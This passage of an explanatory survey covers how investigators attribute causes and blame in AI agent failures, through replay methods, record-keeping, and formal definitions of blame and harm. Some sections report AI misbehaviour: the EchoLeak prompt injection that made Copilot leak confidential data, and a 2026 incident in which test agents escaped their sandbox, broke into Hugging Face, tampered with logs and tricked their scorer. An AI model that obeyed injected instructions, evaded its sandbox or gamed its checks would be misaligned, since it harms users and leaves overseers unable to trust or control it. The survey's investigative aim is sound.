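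These measurements are noisy because most use 16 continuations on each side of the step. A real fall from 0.4 to 0.3 would look like no fall about a third of the time, and a harmless step would often seem to cause a small fall. Large falls are harder to miss, and only 4 of the 95 different steps the researchers measured showed a fall of 0.2 or more.

The readers seem to have looked for places where a mistake becomes visible. Edits to the code made up 31% of the models' answers but only 6% of the decisive steps. In about 81% of the decisive steps, the agent was only reading something. An agent may adopt a wrong explanation of a bug while looking through files and write it into the code several steps later. Some models also found mistakes too readily. Shen and colleagues had mixed in ten successful runs, and each of the two GPT-6 models found a mistake in eight of them, while the human found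 a mistake in only one.

A step can cause a failure even if the chance of success barely changes there. If the maintenance agent skips nearly every backup, a reader who names a skipped backup as the cause is right by the but-for test, but the chance of success barely drops at that step because it already reflected how often the agent skips backups.

The useful comparison for deciding when to restart an agent is between its chance of success if it carries on and its chance if it starts afresh with the steps still left. Shen and colleagues calculated what would happen if a controller restarted the agent as soon as the chance from a fresh start was at least 0.10 higher. Expected success would rise from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the step a model had named would lower expected success by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the models would also have interrupted successful runs.

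The calculation favours the measured curves because it assumes that a controller using them would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. In 240 real restarts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, below the predicted 45% but above the 26% estimated for carrying on. Tracing the curves also takes too many reruns to be practical, but it shows how much a method that needs fewer reruns could gain from the right information.

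The evidence comes from one benchmark with few informative tasks, and from two agents of the same model family. The second, weaker agent gave similar results, with 14 of 240 answers landing on the decisive step, but 58% of its continuations ran out of steps. All four models came from OpenAI, and there was only one human reader. Claude Opus 5.5, which Shen and colleagues tested separately, did no better than the human reader at finding drops.

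### Scoring a diagnosis by its repair

ReplayRCA, by Canale and Soulis, scores a model's choice of step without needing a label for the decisive one. The model reads a failed run of an agent that handles orders and refunds for a simulated retailer, then chooses one step and a replacement action for it. The model's score is the agent's success rate after that change minus its success rate in a placebo rerun with the original action.

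Thirteen models diagnosed 62 failures. Grok 4.7 had the best score, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63), and the lowest score was +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results do not establish a ranking. The four Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, which lowered one model's score by 15 points. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

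The last-step rule does badly under this scoring. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol always change the final step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1, even though it could still choose the new action. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth when scored on repairs, but it would have ranked first if the right answer had been the step that most other models chose.

So a model that reads a transcript can often find a place where one action would help, even if readers rarely agree with a label or a curve about which step was decisive. The failures suited this because Canale and Soulis kept only those where the agent also failed at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered when restarted. These errors are habitual, and comparing them with a correct action reveals them.

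A model can also score well by doing the agent's work. If it calculates the right refund and inserts it, it has repaired the run, even if it hasn't identified why the agent got the amount wrong. Replacement actions that redid the faulty operation gained 46.5 points on average, and those that made the agent read something it had skipped gained 41.1, but the two averages come from different failures.

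### When several steps deserve the blame

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that low scores on benchmarks like Who&When come from insisting on one right answer. For the paper, three experts independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step that helped cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

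In and colleagues then ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them. They ran each language model three times and ranked its answers in the same way. To compare the rankings, they used a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for a perfect match. On hand-built teams of agents, whose runs averaged 33 steps, the best model scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13. On automatically built teams, whose runs averaged about 8 steps, the best model scored 0.79 and a random ranking scored 0.31.

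The maintenance run supports their main point, since both errors are actual causes and a benchmark that accepts only one wrongly rejects the other. Shen and colleagues' curves also support it, since most of them fell gradually. But disagreement between experts doesn't show that they are all right. An expert can mark a step that made no difference, as the human reader in Shen and colleagues' study sometimes did, and a model that has learned to match the experts' judgments will reproduce that mistake. The score of 0.44 on the longer runs is also far from perfect. The main comparison is with a random ranking, so it doesn't show how well a simple rule based on position would do.

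People agree more when the question is coarser. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators decided whether the agent or a defect in the task was to blame for failures on a software benchmark, and their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The best automatic judge, which could run code and tests instead of only reading, reached 0.83 agreement with people.

### A good place to repair is not always a cause

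A step where a correct action would repair the run is often also a step that caused the failure. If the correct action always leads to success, it would also have succeeded with the recorded run's random draws, so the original action was a but-for cause. Five successes in five continuations don't prove that the correct action always succeeds, since the 95% interval for its success rate extends down to 0.57, but more continuations can narrow that interval.

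A repair can also work at a step where nothing went wrong. Suppose the server keeps deleted folders for an hour. The maintenance agent could then restore the folder at step 3 instead of writing its report. This would save the data every time and would score as well as correcting the deletion. Few people would say that writing the report caused the loss. At most, the agent failed to prevent it, and whether that failure counts as a cause depends on what the agent was supposed to do.

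The best repair depends on which agent continues the run afterwards, whereas the cause of a past failure depends on the agent that was actually running. Liao and Liang describe a household task in which the same correction, going to the fridge, worked best at step 0 for a small model and at step 20 for a larger one. The larger model already succeeded from step 0 without help, so correcting it there made no difference.

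Reading the log was a poor way to choose repairs in that environment. Liao and Liang gave a reasoning model the log and a list of possible repairs, and told it which agent would carry them out. The agent's chance of success was 0.53 lower with the model's choices than with choices based on the agent's own reruns. The log did not show what was inside closed containers, and when the researchers added this information, the gap fell to 0.19. The model then usually found the right action, but it chose the best place for it in only 47% of runs.

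Repair scores can even be highest for a step that made no difference to the recorded outcome. Suppose that either maintenance error alone would have lost the data. Correcting the deletion scores 0, because the backup is still missing. Making the backup scores 0.70, because the agent then chooses a folder again with new random draws and usually picks the right one. With the recorded run's draws, it would have deleted the wrong folder anyway, and the backup would not have saved the data.

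## What records and replays does an incident investigation need?

Every method that reruns an agent requires restoring the agent and its environment to an earlier state. Researchers can often do this because they control the test environment and can save its state during the run. After a real incident, an investigator has only what the company kept, and the agent may have destroyed what it was working on.

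### What an investigator has to restore

Pakhomov and Nijkamp divide the state of a run into the environment, the process (what the running program holds in memory) and the message history the agent sees. To replay the run, an investigator also needs the same model and the same code around it.

| Part of the run | What to restore | What is often gone |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Files, databases, accounts, the state of each tool | Live web pages, other people's reactions, anything the agent destroyed |
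| Process | The position in each stream of random numbers, open connections, cached data | Anything that existed only in memory |
| Message history | Instructions, tool outputs, written reasoning, actions | Logs that the company has deleted to save space or protect privacy |
| Model and scaffold | Exact model version, settings, system prompt, code | Versions that the provider has changed or withdrawn |

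Some parts of an incident can't be replayed exactly, even with good records. A customer who has already read the agent's email can't react to a different one as if it were the first. The maintenance agent's files can't be recovered, so an investigator would have to build a substitute folder and assume that the agent would treat it the same way.

Rebuilding a run can fail even in a laboratory. Shen and colleagues re-executed their coding agent's recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment, and after each step compared the output and the changed files with the record. This worked for 70 of 94 runs. The others printed values that changed from one execution to the next, so the researchers replaced them with other runs where they could, which an investigator with only one run can't do.

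### Identical copies of the wrong run

In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's first experiment, copies of the same saved state often behaved differently because their tools failed at random. In a follow-up, the researchers gave all five copies of each state the original run's seed (the number that starts the random-number generator). The copies then agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

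As with token sampling, using the same seed was not enough, because each copy restarted the random number sequence. Once the researchers also saved and restored the position in the sequence, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states at both failure rates.

Suppose the agent in the maintenance run uses one random number per step, and an investigator restores it to just before step 2 but mistakenly restarts the random sequence. The agent now chooses a folder with U₁, the number that decided whether it made a backup, instead of U₂. In the recorded run U₁ was also below 0.3, so the agent deletes the wrong folder again and the replay matches by coincidence. If the agent had instead made the backup and then deleted the wrong folder, U₁ would be at least 0.3. The agent would then choose the right folder in every replay, and the investigator might conclude that the mistake could not be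 reproduced.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's script repeated failed calls until they worked, so every copy reached the same final result as the original, and comparing only final results would not have revealed the problem. In another test environment, they copied saved database files back into place, but the program kept using the old data in its memory and gave no error message. They noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one. Neither experiment involved a language model, so it is still unclear how often such faults would change what a real agent does.

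### Two kinds of agreement

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. The investigator should restore a state of the run, change only the suspected item, and let the same agent continue. The investigator should also replay the run without the change and report how well it matches a reference run, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp call a replay certificate. A less demanding method would be acceptable if someone had validated it against such experiments.

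How closely a replay must match the original run depends on the question. A claim about what would have happened in that particular run requires pathwise agreement, where a replay with nothing changed repeats the same actions and outputs step by step. A claim about how often harm follows from a step requires only distributional agreement, where outcomes occur about as often after the state is restored as they did before. For example, if a maintenance agent deletes the wrong folder in about 30% of continuations both before and after its state is restored, the replays are good enough for estimating the chance of loss, but they may still be useless for finding out what U₂ was in the original run.

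After an incident, the investigator has only one original run and can't measure how often its outcomes occur. The investigator can instead rebuild the state by re-executing the recorded steps from the start, then use continuations from that state as the reference. In the experiment with random tool failures, this method matched the original run in all 24 states, as long as it used the same seed.

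The suspected item also has to be the only difference. Suppose an investigator edits the maintenance agent's history to say that it made a backup, but leaves the server without one. The reruns would measure how the message affects the agent's choice of folder, in a situation that could not arise if the log were accurate. To measure the effect of the backup itself, the investigator has to change both the message and the server, or start the reruns before step 1.

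A log that stores the text of each message but not its source would be a poor basis for a replay, because the labelled source can change how a model responds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented wrong claims from a model's own reasoning, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models then corrected the claims more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

Their own attempt to find causes by counting shows why they want experiments. In a set of attacks on agents, 84.6% of the tasks analyzed delivered the attack through an online service's response. That route also accounted for 84.9% of the successful attacks, about what we would expect if it were no more dangerous than the others.

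The standard is still a proposal. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no earlier agent replay method that reported a measured certificate, and they have not yet applied the full standard to an agent.

### Why hosted models vary at temperature zero

Pathwise agreement may be impossible when the model runs on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to a hosted model with identical text and the same seed, and none of the four calls they could compare reproduced the original answer. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls reproduced the original answers. The hosted test was tiny, and the service may have ignored the seed.

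Setting the temperature to 0 does not prevent this, because the servers' rounding still varies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

A server handles requests from many users in batches, and to save time it adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic can alter the last digits of a token's score. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher.

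Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. Exact replay is therefore possible, but it is slower. In a test with a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds instead of 26.

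Hardware and model updates also make runs vary. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that a provider is likely to send successive requests to different processors, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may change the model behind a name without announcing it. A log that contains only the model's name may therefore not show which model ran. Shah found that runs replayed exactly when the model ran locally with a fixed seed and handled one request at a time.

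None of this variation comes from the random-number generator, so saving the generator's state does not capture it. Saving the model's outputs helps more, because an investigator can then replay them up to the step in question without running the model again.

### Replaying the recorded answers

SymTrace, the tool behind *Repair or Resample?*, works this way. It saves every request that the agents send to a model or a tool, together with the reply. A replay then has four steps:

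1. Restart the agents on the same task.
2. Check each request against the record, and stop if they don't match.
3. Return the saved reply instead of a new one.
4. At the chosen step, make the change and let the agents continue with live models and tools.

Luan and colleagues tested SymTrace on SymFail, their set of 536 failures by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Rerunning a task from the start reproduced the same failure 67.97% of the time, and replaying the record up to the point of failure raised this to 80.78%. The failure recurred in all three attempts in 41.42% of cases with full reruns and 52.43% with replay. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a check of 72 of its judgments found five clear mistakes.

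The gain was modest largely because most replays were short. In 71% of cases, only two or three recorded steps came before the failure, and in those cases replay added about 10 percentage points. With nine or more recorded steps, it added about 26 points. Everything after the chosen step also ran live, so outside services could respond differently than they had in the original run. In one case, Wikipedia had answered a request normally in the original run but returned a "too many requests" error during the replay.

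Luan and colleagues then tried to repair the failures. They used fixed rules and a language model to pick out a suspicious step, and the agents continued from there with advice suited to the problem. One such intervention repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 6.90% for up to three full restarts. Similar interventions repaired 3.73% at a random step and 1.31% at the last step, so replay alone doesn't explain the higher repair rate. The experiment tested the choice of step and the advice together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

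A successful rerun is weak evidence about the original failure, because outcomes can change between runs. When researchers reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed. A rerun can also succeed without fixing the original problem. In one task, the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the pages they collected lacked the data. In one full rerun, they still had no data, but their score improved because they gave the accepted answer, 30%, which they said relied on general historical patterns.

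Saved replies also don't recreate the tools' effects. Suppose the maintenance agent made a backup, and an investigator replays that step from the record. The agent receives the message that the backup is complete, but the test server has no backup, so a later deletion would wrongly seem to cause permanent loss. Luan and colleagues say the investigator must then restore the tool's state or safely repeat the original action. They did not exclude cases with this problem from their tests.

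### What developers should keep

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan list the records that would let an outsider investigate. They ask the companies that build and run agents to keep:

- the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with times and identifiers;
- the exact model version, its settings and random seeds, and a log of changes to training and code;
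- for each tool, what the agent tried to do, what came back, any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after.

They also want companies to give investigators secure access to the system itself after severe incidents, with the same version and software environment. The list covers most of what a replay requires, including seeds, but it omits the positions in the random streams. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment suggests that an investigator who followed the list exactly could produce copies that match one another but not the incident.

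Logs contain private data and cost money to store, so companies have reasons not to keep everything. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. If a customer takes six weeks to discover that an agent corrupted her accounts, the provider may already have deleted the evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records longer once somebody opens an investigation, and from the start for risky work, such as helping with financial decisions.

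Ezell and colleagues illustrate the value of such records with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Nobody can tell from the public information whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Activity logs and the model's written reasoning could help settle this, although Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always match what produced the action.

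### One root cause or several factors

Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups. System factors include training data and the system prompt, contextual factors include the task and the available tools, and cognitive errors are faults in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. For the maintenance run, an investigator might list training that rewarded speed, permission to delete folders without a backup, and the choice of the wrong folder. Each of these is a hypothesis that needs its own test.

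Sometimes no single factor is enough to cause an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI thought a combination of several changes might have caused the problem, although each had looked beneficial alone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, names a probable cause and then lists contributing factors. In 2018, an Uber test car with automated driving killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The board said the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and the state's insufficient oversight of testing.

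The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objects to singling out a root cause. In her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that an investigator can always trace the chain of events further back, so the investigator chooses where it starts. Investigators often stop at an operator's mistake and never ask why the company's controls allowed it to do harm.

The definitions of actual causation support part of this objection. Both maintenance errors are but-for causes, and nothing in the equations marks either as the root cause. But a report that lists 20 factors without testing any of them is not much better than one that names a single cause. It is safer to state, for each factor, what the investigator compared it with and how much difference it made.

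### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the resulting investigations, which include a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

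The outcome is well documented. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and took full control of at least one. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know at first which model was behind them. OpenAI had to supply that information. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model involved as an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. If OpenAI did not keep that prototype, nobody could rerun these agents.

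An investigator needs a copy of the logs that the agents cannot change. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board, and that they tried to tamper with logs, among other attempts to trick the test's scorer. A full replay would also have to restore all the agents, the message board and Hugging Face's servers as they were that week.

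The independent investigators had limited time and examined a limited period. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, while Redwood Research's page on the investigation (2026) gives the period in scope as June 26 to July 13.

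The dates matter because some suspected causes came before July 7. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, and staff decided not to stop the evaluation. An analysis that starts on July 7 can explain how the agents carried out the attack but not why they were still running.

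OpenAI concluded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline makes a stronger claim, since an earlier response might not have prevented the breach. To support that claim, an investigator would have to say what OpenAI would have done differently on June 27. Closing the escape route might have stopped the attack, but pausing the evaluation for a day and restarting it with the flaw still open might not have.

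The Next Web also reports OpenAI's finding that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Replaying the July run can't test whether this caused the breach, because the training shaped the model before the run began. Investigators would have to compare the model with one trained without those rewards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

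### What a causal finding should state

A reader can check a claim about cause only if it comes with enough detail to repeat the comparison. For the maintenance run, an investigator who had made 50 reruns with a backup and 50 without could report:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Permanent loss of the server's files by the end of the run |
| Comparison action | Making the backup at step 1 instead of skipping it |
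| Treatment of chance | Fresh randomness in all later steps |
| Replay agreement | Recorded actions on a restored server gave the recorded tool outputs in 20 of 20 replays |
| Number of runs | 50 with the backup, 50 without |
| Result and uncertainty | Loss in 0 of 50 against 15 of 50; difference 0.30, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.44 |

This supports the claim that skipping the backup raised the chance of loss. The claim that a backup would have saved the data in the recorded run needs a further calculation. With no losses in 50 runs, the chance of loss after a backup could still be as high as 0.07. If the chance without a backup is 0.30, the bounds for same-luck counterfactuals give a probability of at least 1 − 0.07/0.30, or about 0.77, that the data would have survived.

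The investigator can raise that figure without more runs by forcing the wrong deletion in all 50 runs that include a backup. If the data survive every time, the chance of loss after both a backup and a wrong deletion is at most 0.07. The backup would then have saved the data with probability at least 0.93, provided that making a backup does not make the wrong deletion more likely.

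## When does causing a harm deserve blame?

Skipping a backup can cause a loss without anyone deserving blame, because blame also depends on what the agent knew or should have known.

### Blame as expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern calculate the degree of blame, or expected responsibility, as follows:

blame = Σ P(s) × r(s)

The sum runs over the situations s that the agent considers possible just before it acts. P(s) is the probability the agent gives to s, and r(s) is the degree of responsibility its act would have in s.

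In their main example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullet had been certain he was firing a blank, his responsibility would still be 1 but his blame would be 0.

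When the maintenance agent skips the backup, there is a 0.3 chance that it will then delete the wrong folder. Its responsibility for the loss is 1 if it does, and otherwise there is no loss. Its blame for skipping the backup is therefore 0.3, provided its beliefs match the real probabilities. Its blame for the deletion depends on what it believed about the backup. Suppose it believed there was a 5% chance that the folder contained live data. The deletion caused the loss whatever the agent believed, but its blame is 0.05 if it knew there was no backup and 0 if it was sure there was one.

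### Alternatives and their cost

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions an agent could have taken. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the act a with each available alternative a′:

δ = max(0, P(harm | a) − P(harm | a′))

blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × [N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))] / N

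Here c is the cost of an act, such as effort, time or danger. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The act's blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives. Cost matters because we don't usually blame someone for failing to save a stranger if doing so would have meant his own death.

For the skipped backup, δ is 0.30 − 0 = 0.30. Let N be 100, and suppose skipping the backup costs nothing. If making the backup would have cost 10, the blameworthiness is 0.30 × 90/100 = 0.27. If it would have required taking a hospital's servers offline, at a cost of 80, the blameworthiness is 0.06. Raising N to 1,000 would change that 0.06 to 0.276. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to depend on the situation, so two evaluators can agree on every fact and still assign very different blame.

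Intention can be defined separately from blame. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act made no difference to that outcome. If an agent skips a backup to finish sooner and files are lost, it did not intend the loss, because it would have skipped the backup even if the files had been safe either way.

### Groups

The formula assigns individuals too little blame when many people cause a harm together. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe a lake with 100 fishermen, where the fish will die out if at least 10 fishermen overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least 10 others to overfish, so his own restraint would hardly change the risk. The formula therefore gives every fisherman a blameworthiness close to 0.

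They solve this by asking what the group could have done if it had coordinated, for example by fining anyone who overfished. They compare the probability of harm with and without that effort, and reduce the difference to allow for the burden of coordinating. A group of fishermen with no common language gets little blame, while a group that could easily have reached an agreement gets a lot. They then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members.

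In another example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven and fails because five members vote no. One of the five believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, which gave the bill a 54% chance of passing without her vote. She also believed that if all seven applied social pressure, each of the others would have a 95% chance of voting yes, and the bill would almost certainly pass. This increase of 0.453 in the probability of passing, reduced for cost, gives a group blameworthiness of 0.39, and her share is 0.073. A colleague with the same beliefs who could have changed her own vote at a quarter of the cost has a share of 0.120. The seven shares need not add up to the group's blame, because each is calculated from that member's own beliefs and costs.

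Not everyone thinks group blame can be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher Cooper, who compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the ingredients in combination rather than in fixed amounts from each. With a team of AI agents, the developer who connects them decides how easily they can coordinate, and may deserve much of the blame if they can't.

### Harms that would have happened anyway

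In the earlier customer table example, suppose the clean-up agent knew that the migration agent would delete the table a minute later. Its own command did not change the chance of loss, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives it no blame. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, objects to this kind of result because it implies that if every member of a firing squad is certain that the others will shoot, nobody is responsible for the death.

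Braham and van Hees had proposed asking whether the agent could have made itself less likely to cause the harm. Beckers objects with an example in which an assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will set off a bomb, and flips a second switch that makes the explosion certain. Because of the wiring, flipping the switch makes the assassin a cause only if the colleague does nothing, which has a 40% chance. If he had left the switch alone, he would have been a cause if the colleague acted, which has a 60% chance. Flipping the switch therefore minimised his chance of causing the explosion, even though it guaranteed that the bomb would go off.

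Beckers therefore puts the probability of the harm first. On his definition, an agent is morally responsible for a harm if it caused the harm and believed that some alternative would have either

- made the harm less likely, or
- left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

The clean-up agent is responsible under the second condition. The degree of responsibility is

d = (fall in the chance of harm) + α × (fall in the chance of causing it)

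where the comparison is with the best available alternative and α sets the weight of the second part. The clean-up agent's degree is α, and for the skipped backup it is 0.30 + 0.30α. The choice of α is as open as the choice of N.

Beckers also prefers his own definition of causation to the Halpern–Pearl one here. Suppose a gang leader orders his men to join him in shooting a victim, and any one of the shots would have been fatal. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts only the leader as a cause, so his men would escape responsibility, as would AI agents that carried out a coordinating agent's harmful order in the same way. Beckers's definition counts each shooter as a cause.

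### Moral luck

Suppose the maintenance agent skips the backup in two runs, then deletes the wrong folder in one and the right folder in the other. It makes the same choice with the same information both times, but only one customer loses data. Philosophers call this problem moral luck. The table, which leaves out cost, adds a third run in which the agent makes the backup.

| What is judged | Skipped backup, data lost | Skipped backup, no loss | Backup made |
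|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: chance of loss at the start | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Choice at step 1: Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Choice and result: Beckers | 0.30 + 0.30α | 0 | 0 |
| Result alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One reason to judge an agent by expected harm is that it controls its choice but not what chance does afterwards. *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents* (2017) treats moral luck as a problem for theories that judge acts by their consequences, since unforeseen events can make a sensible act count as wrong. Judging expected harm also helps reviewers find faults. In 1,000 runs, the agent skips the backup about 300 times and loses data in about 90 of those runs, so a reviewer who looked only at the losses would miss about 210 runs with the same fault.

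But the choice at step 1 was also partly random. We usually take a person's choice to reflect something about that person, but with a different random draw, this agent would have made the backup. Removing luck entirely requires judging the policy instead of the individual run, so the run with a backup gets the same score as the run that lost the data.

Adding up expected harm can also hide how the harm is distributed. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) compares a policy that is certain to harm one particular person with one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of harm. The totals are equal, but people feel differently about the two policies. One remedy is to weight the probabilities before adding them.

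On the other side, a customer who lost data has a claim that a customer whose data survived does not. A bad outcome is also evidence about the risk. If an evaluator thought the agent's rate of deleting the wrong folder was equally likely to be 1% or 30%, a single wrong deletion would make the 30% rate about 97% likely. This evidence matters less for AI agents than for people, because an evaluator may be able to rerun the agent a thousand times, and one more outcome then adds little.

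Over many runs, the two approaches can lead to the same average penalty, so they differ mainly on single runs. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (2022) proposes that an agent in training behaves badly if its actions actually cause a bad outcome. If the agent receives a penalty of 1 for every loss that a skipped backup causes, the penalty averages 0.3 per skipped backup, which is also the expected harm.

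Beckers's comment on a slower assassin, whose bullet misses because the victim has already collapsed, suggests a way to keep both judgments. The assassin is not responsible for the death, but his act is still blameworthy. Similarly, skipping the backup was equally wrong in both runs, but only one run had a loss that anyone could be responsible for.

### Harm compared with what?

Even the word "harm" involves a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but only the second kills people who would have lived without it.

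They measure harm against a default action, which here is no treatment:

harm = Σ P(y* | what happened) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, y* is an outcome that the default action might have led to with the same luck, and U is the value of an outcome to the person affected. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. To get 0.1, we assume that the second treatment is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who would not. The death rates alone are consistent with any value from 0 to 0.2.

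Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that if harm is measured against a default action, the default action itself can never count as harmful. For example, a doctor who takes the default action of following the guidelines still harms a patient who has a rare and severe allergic reaction. They use a default level of well-being instead. On their definition, an act harms someone if it leaves them below that level and is an actual cause of their having this outcome instead of a better one. The default can depend on custom. In the United States, a waiter who gets no tip is worse off than he could expect to be, but in Europe perhaps he is not.

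The definition from Beckers and colleagues also shows where two sides disagree. Suppose a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a fence, injuring its passenger, Bob, less than doing nothing would have. The car harmed Bob, but under their definition this is not strict harm if doing nothing was the only alternative. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. If that was a real option, the harm was strict.

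Richens and colleagues reply that the default action is harmless only in comparison with itself, and that in the allergy case the right comparison is no treatment. They also argue that the rival definition counts too many things as harm. For example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. As with the bodyguard and the watching assassin, the officer's decision is an actual cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition, so the rival definition counts it as harm even though he could not have saved the soldier.

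The definitions can also give different answers about the maintenance run. Suppose the customer paid for a clean-up but not for backups. If "no backup" is the default action, skipping the backup failed to provide a benefit but did no harm. If intact files are the default level of well-being, skipping the backup harmed the customer. A contract stating what the customer could expect would help settle which comparison is fair.

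### Whose knowledge counts?

Every measure of blame needs somebody's beliefs as an input. Chockler and Halpern distinguish what an agent believed before acting, what it should have believed and what it believes afterwards, and note that different legal theories have used each. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also allow for beliefs the agent should have had, which matter when a drunk driver sincerely thinks he is safe or a doctor has not read the warning that came with a drug.

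Blame for a harm an AI agent causes could be judged using at least four sets of information: the model's, the developer's, the deployer's and the user's. The model's information is the right basis for judging whether a step was reasonable given the transcript, and it helps engineers decide whether to fix the choice or the information behind it. But it is hard to establish what a model believes, and a company should not escape blame by keeping information from its agent. The developer can measure error rates over thousands of runs and retrain the model, but may know nothing about a particular server. The deployer, the company that puts the agent to work, sets its permissions and can find out whether other backups exist, but may have to rely on the developer for error rates. The user may know best which files matter, but may have no way of knowing the rest.

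What a party should have known is a better standard for blame than what it actually believed, as long as the evaluator counts only what that party could reasonably have found out before the loss. Judging by belief alone would reward ignorance, because a developer who never tested the agent and assumed it was safe would get less blame than one who measured a 30% error rate.

Each party may also know only part of what makes the agent dangerous. Suppose nobody has backed up a server, and the agent deletes the wrong folder in 30% of runs. The developer knows the error rate but thinks only 1 customer in 100 lacks a backup, and so estimates the risk of losing the data at 0.3%. The deployer knows there is no backup but thinks the agent makes this mistake once in 1,000 runs, and so estimates the risk at 0.1%. The real risk is 30%. Given what each believed, neither deserves much blame, but as a group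 they could have discovered the danger with one conversation. Friedenberg and Halpern admit that it is unclear what a group's beliefs are, and suggest, as one option, using what society thinks a reasonable agent would believe.

### How people assign responsibility

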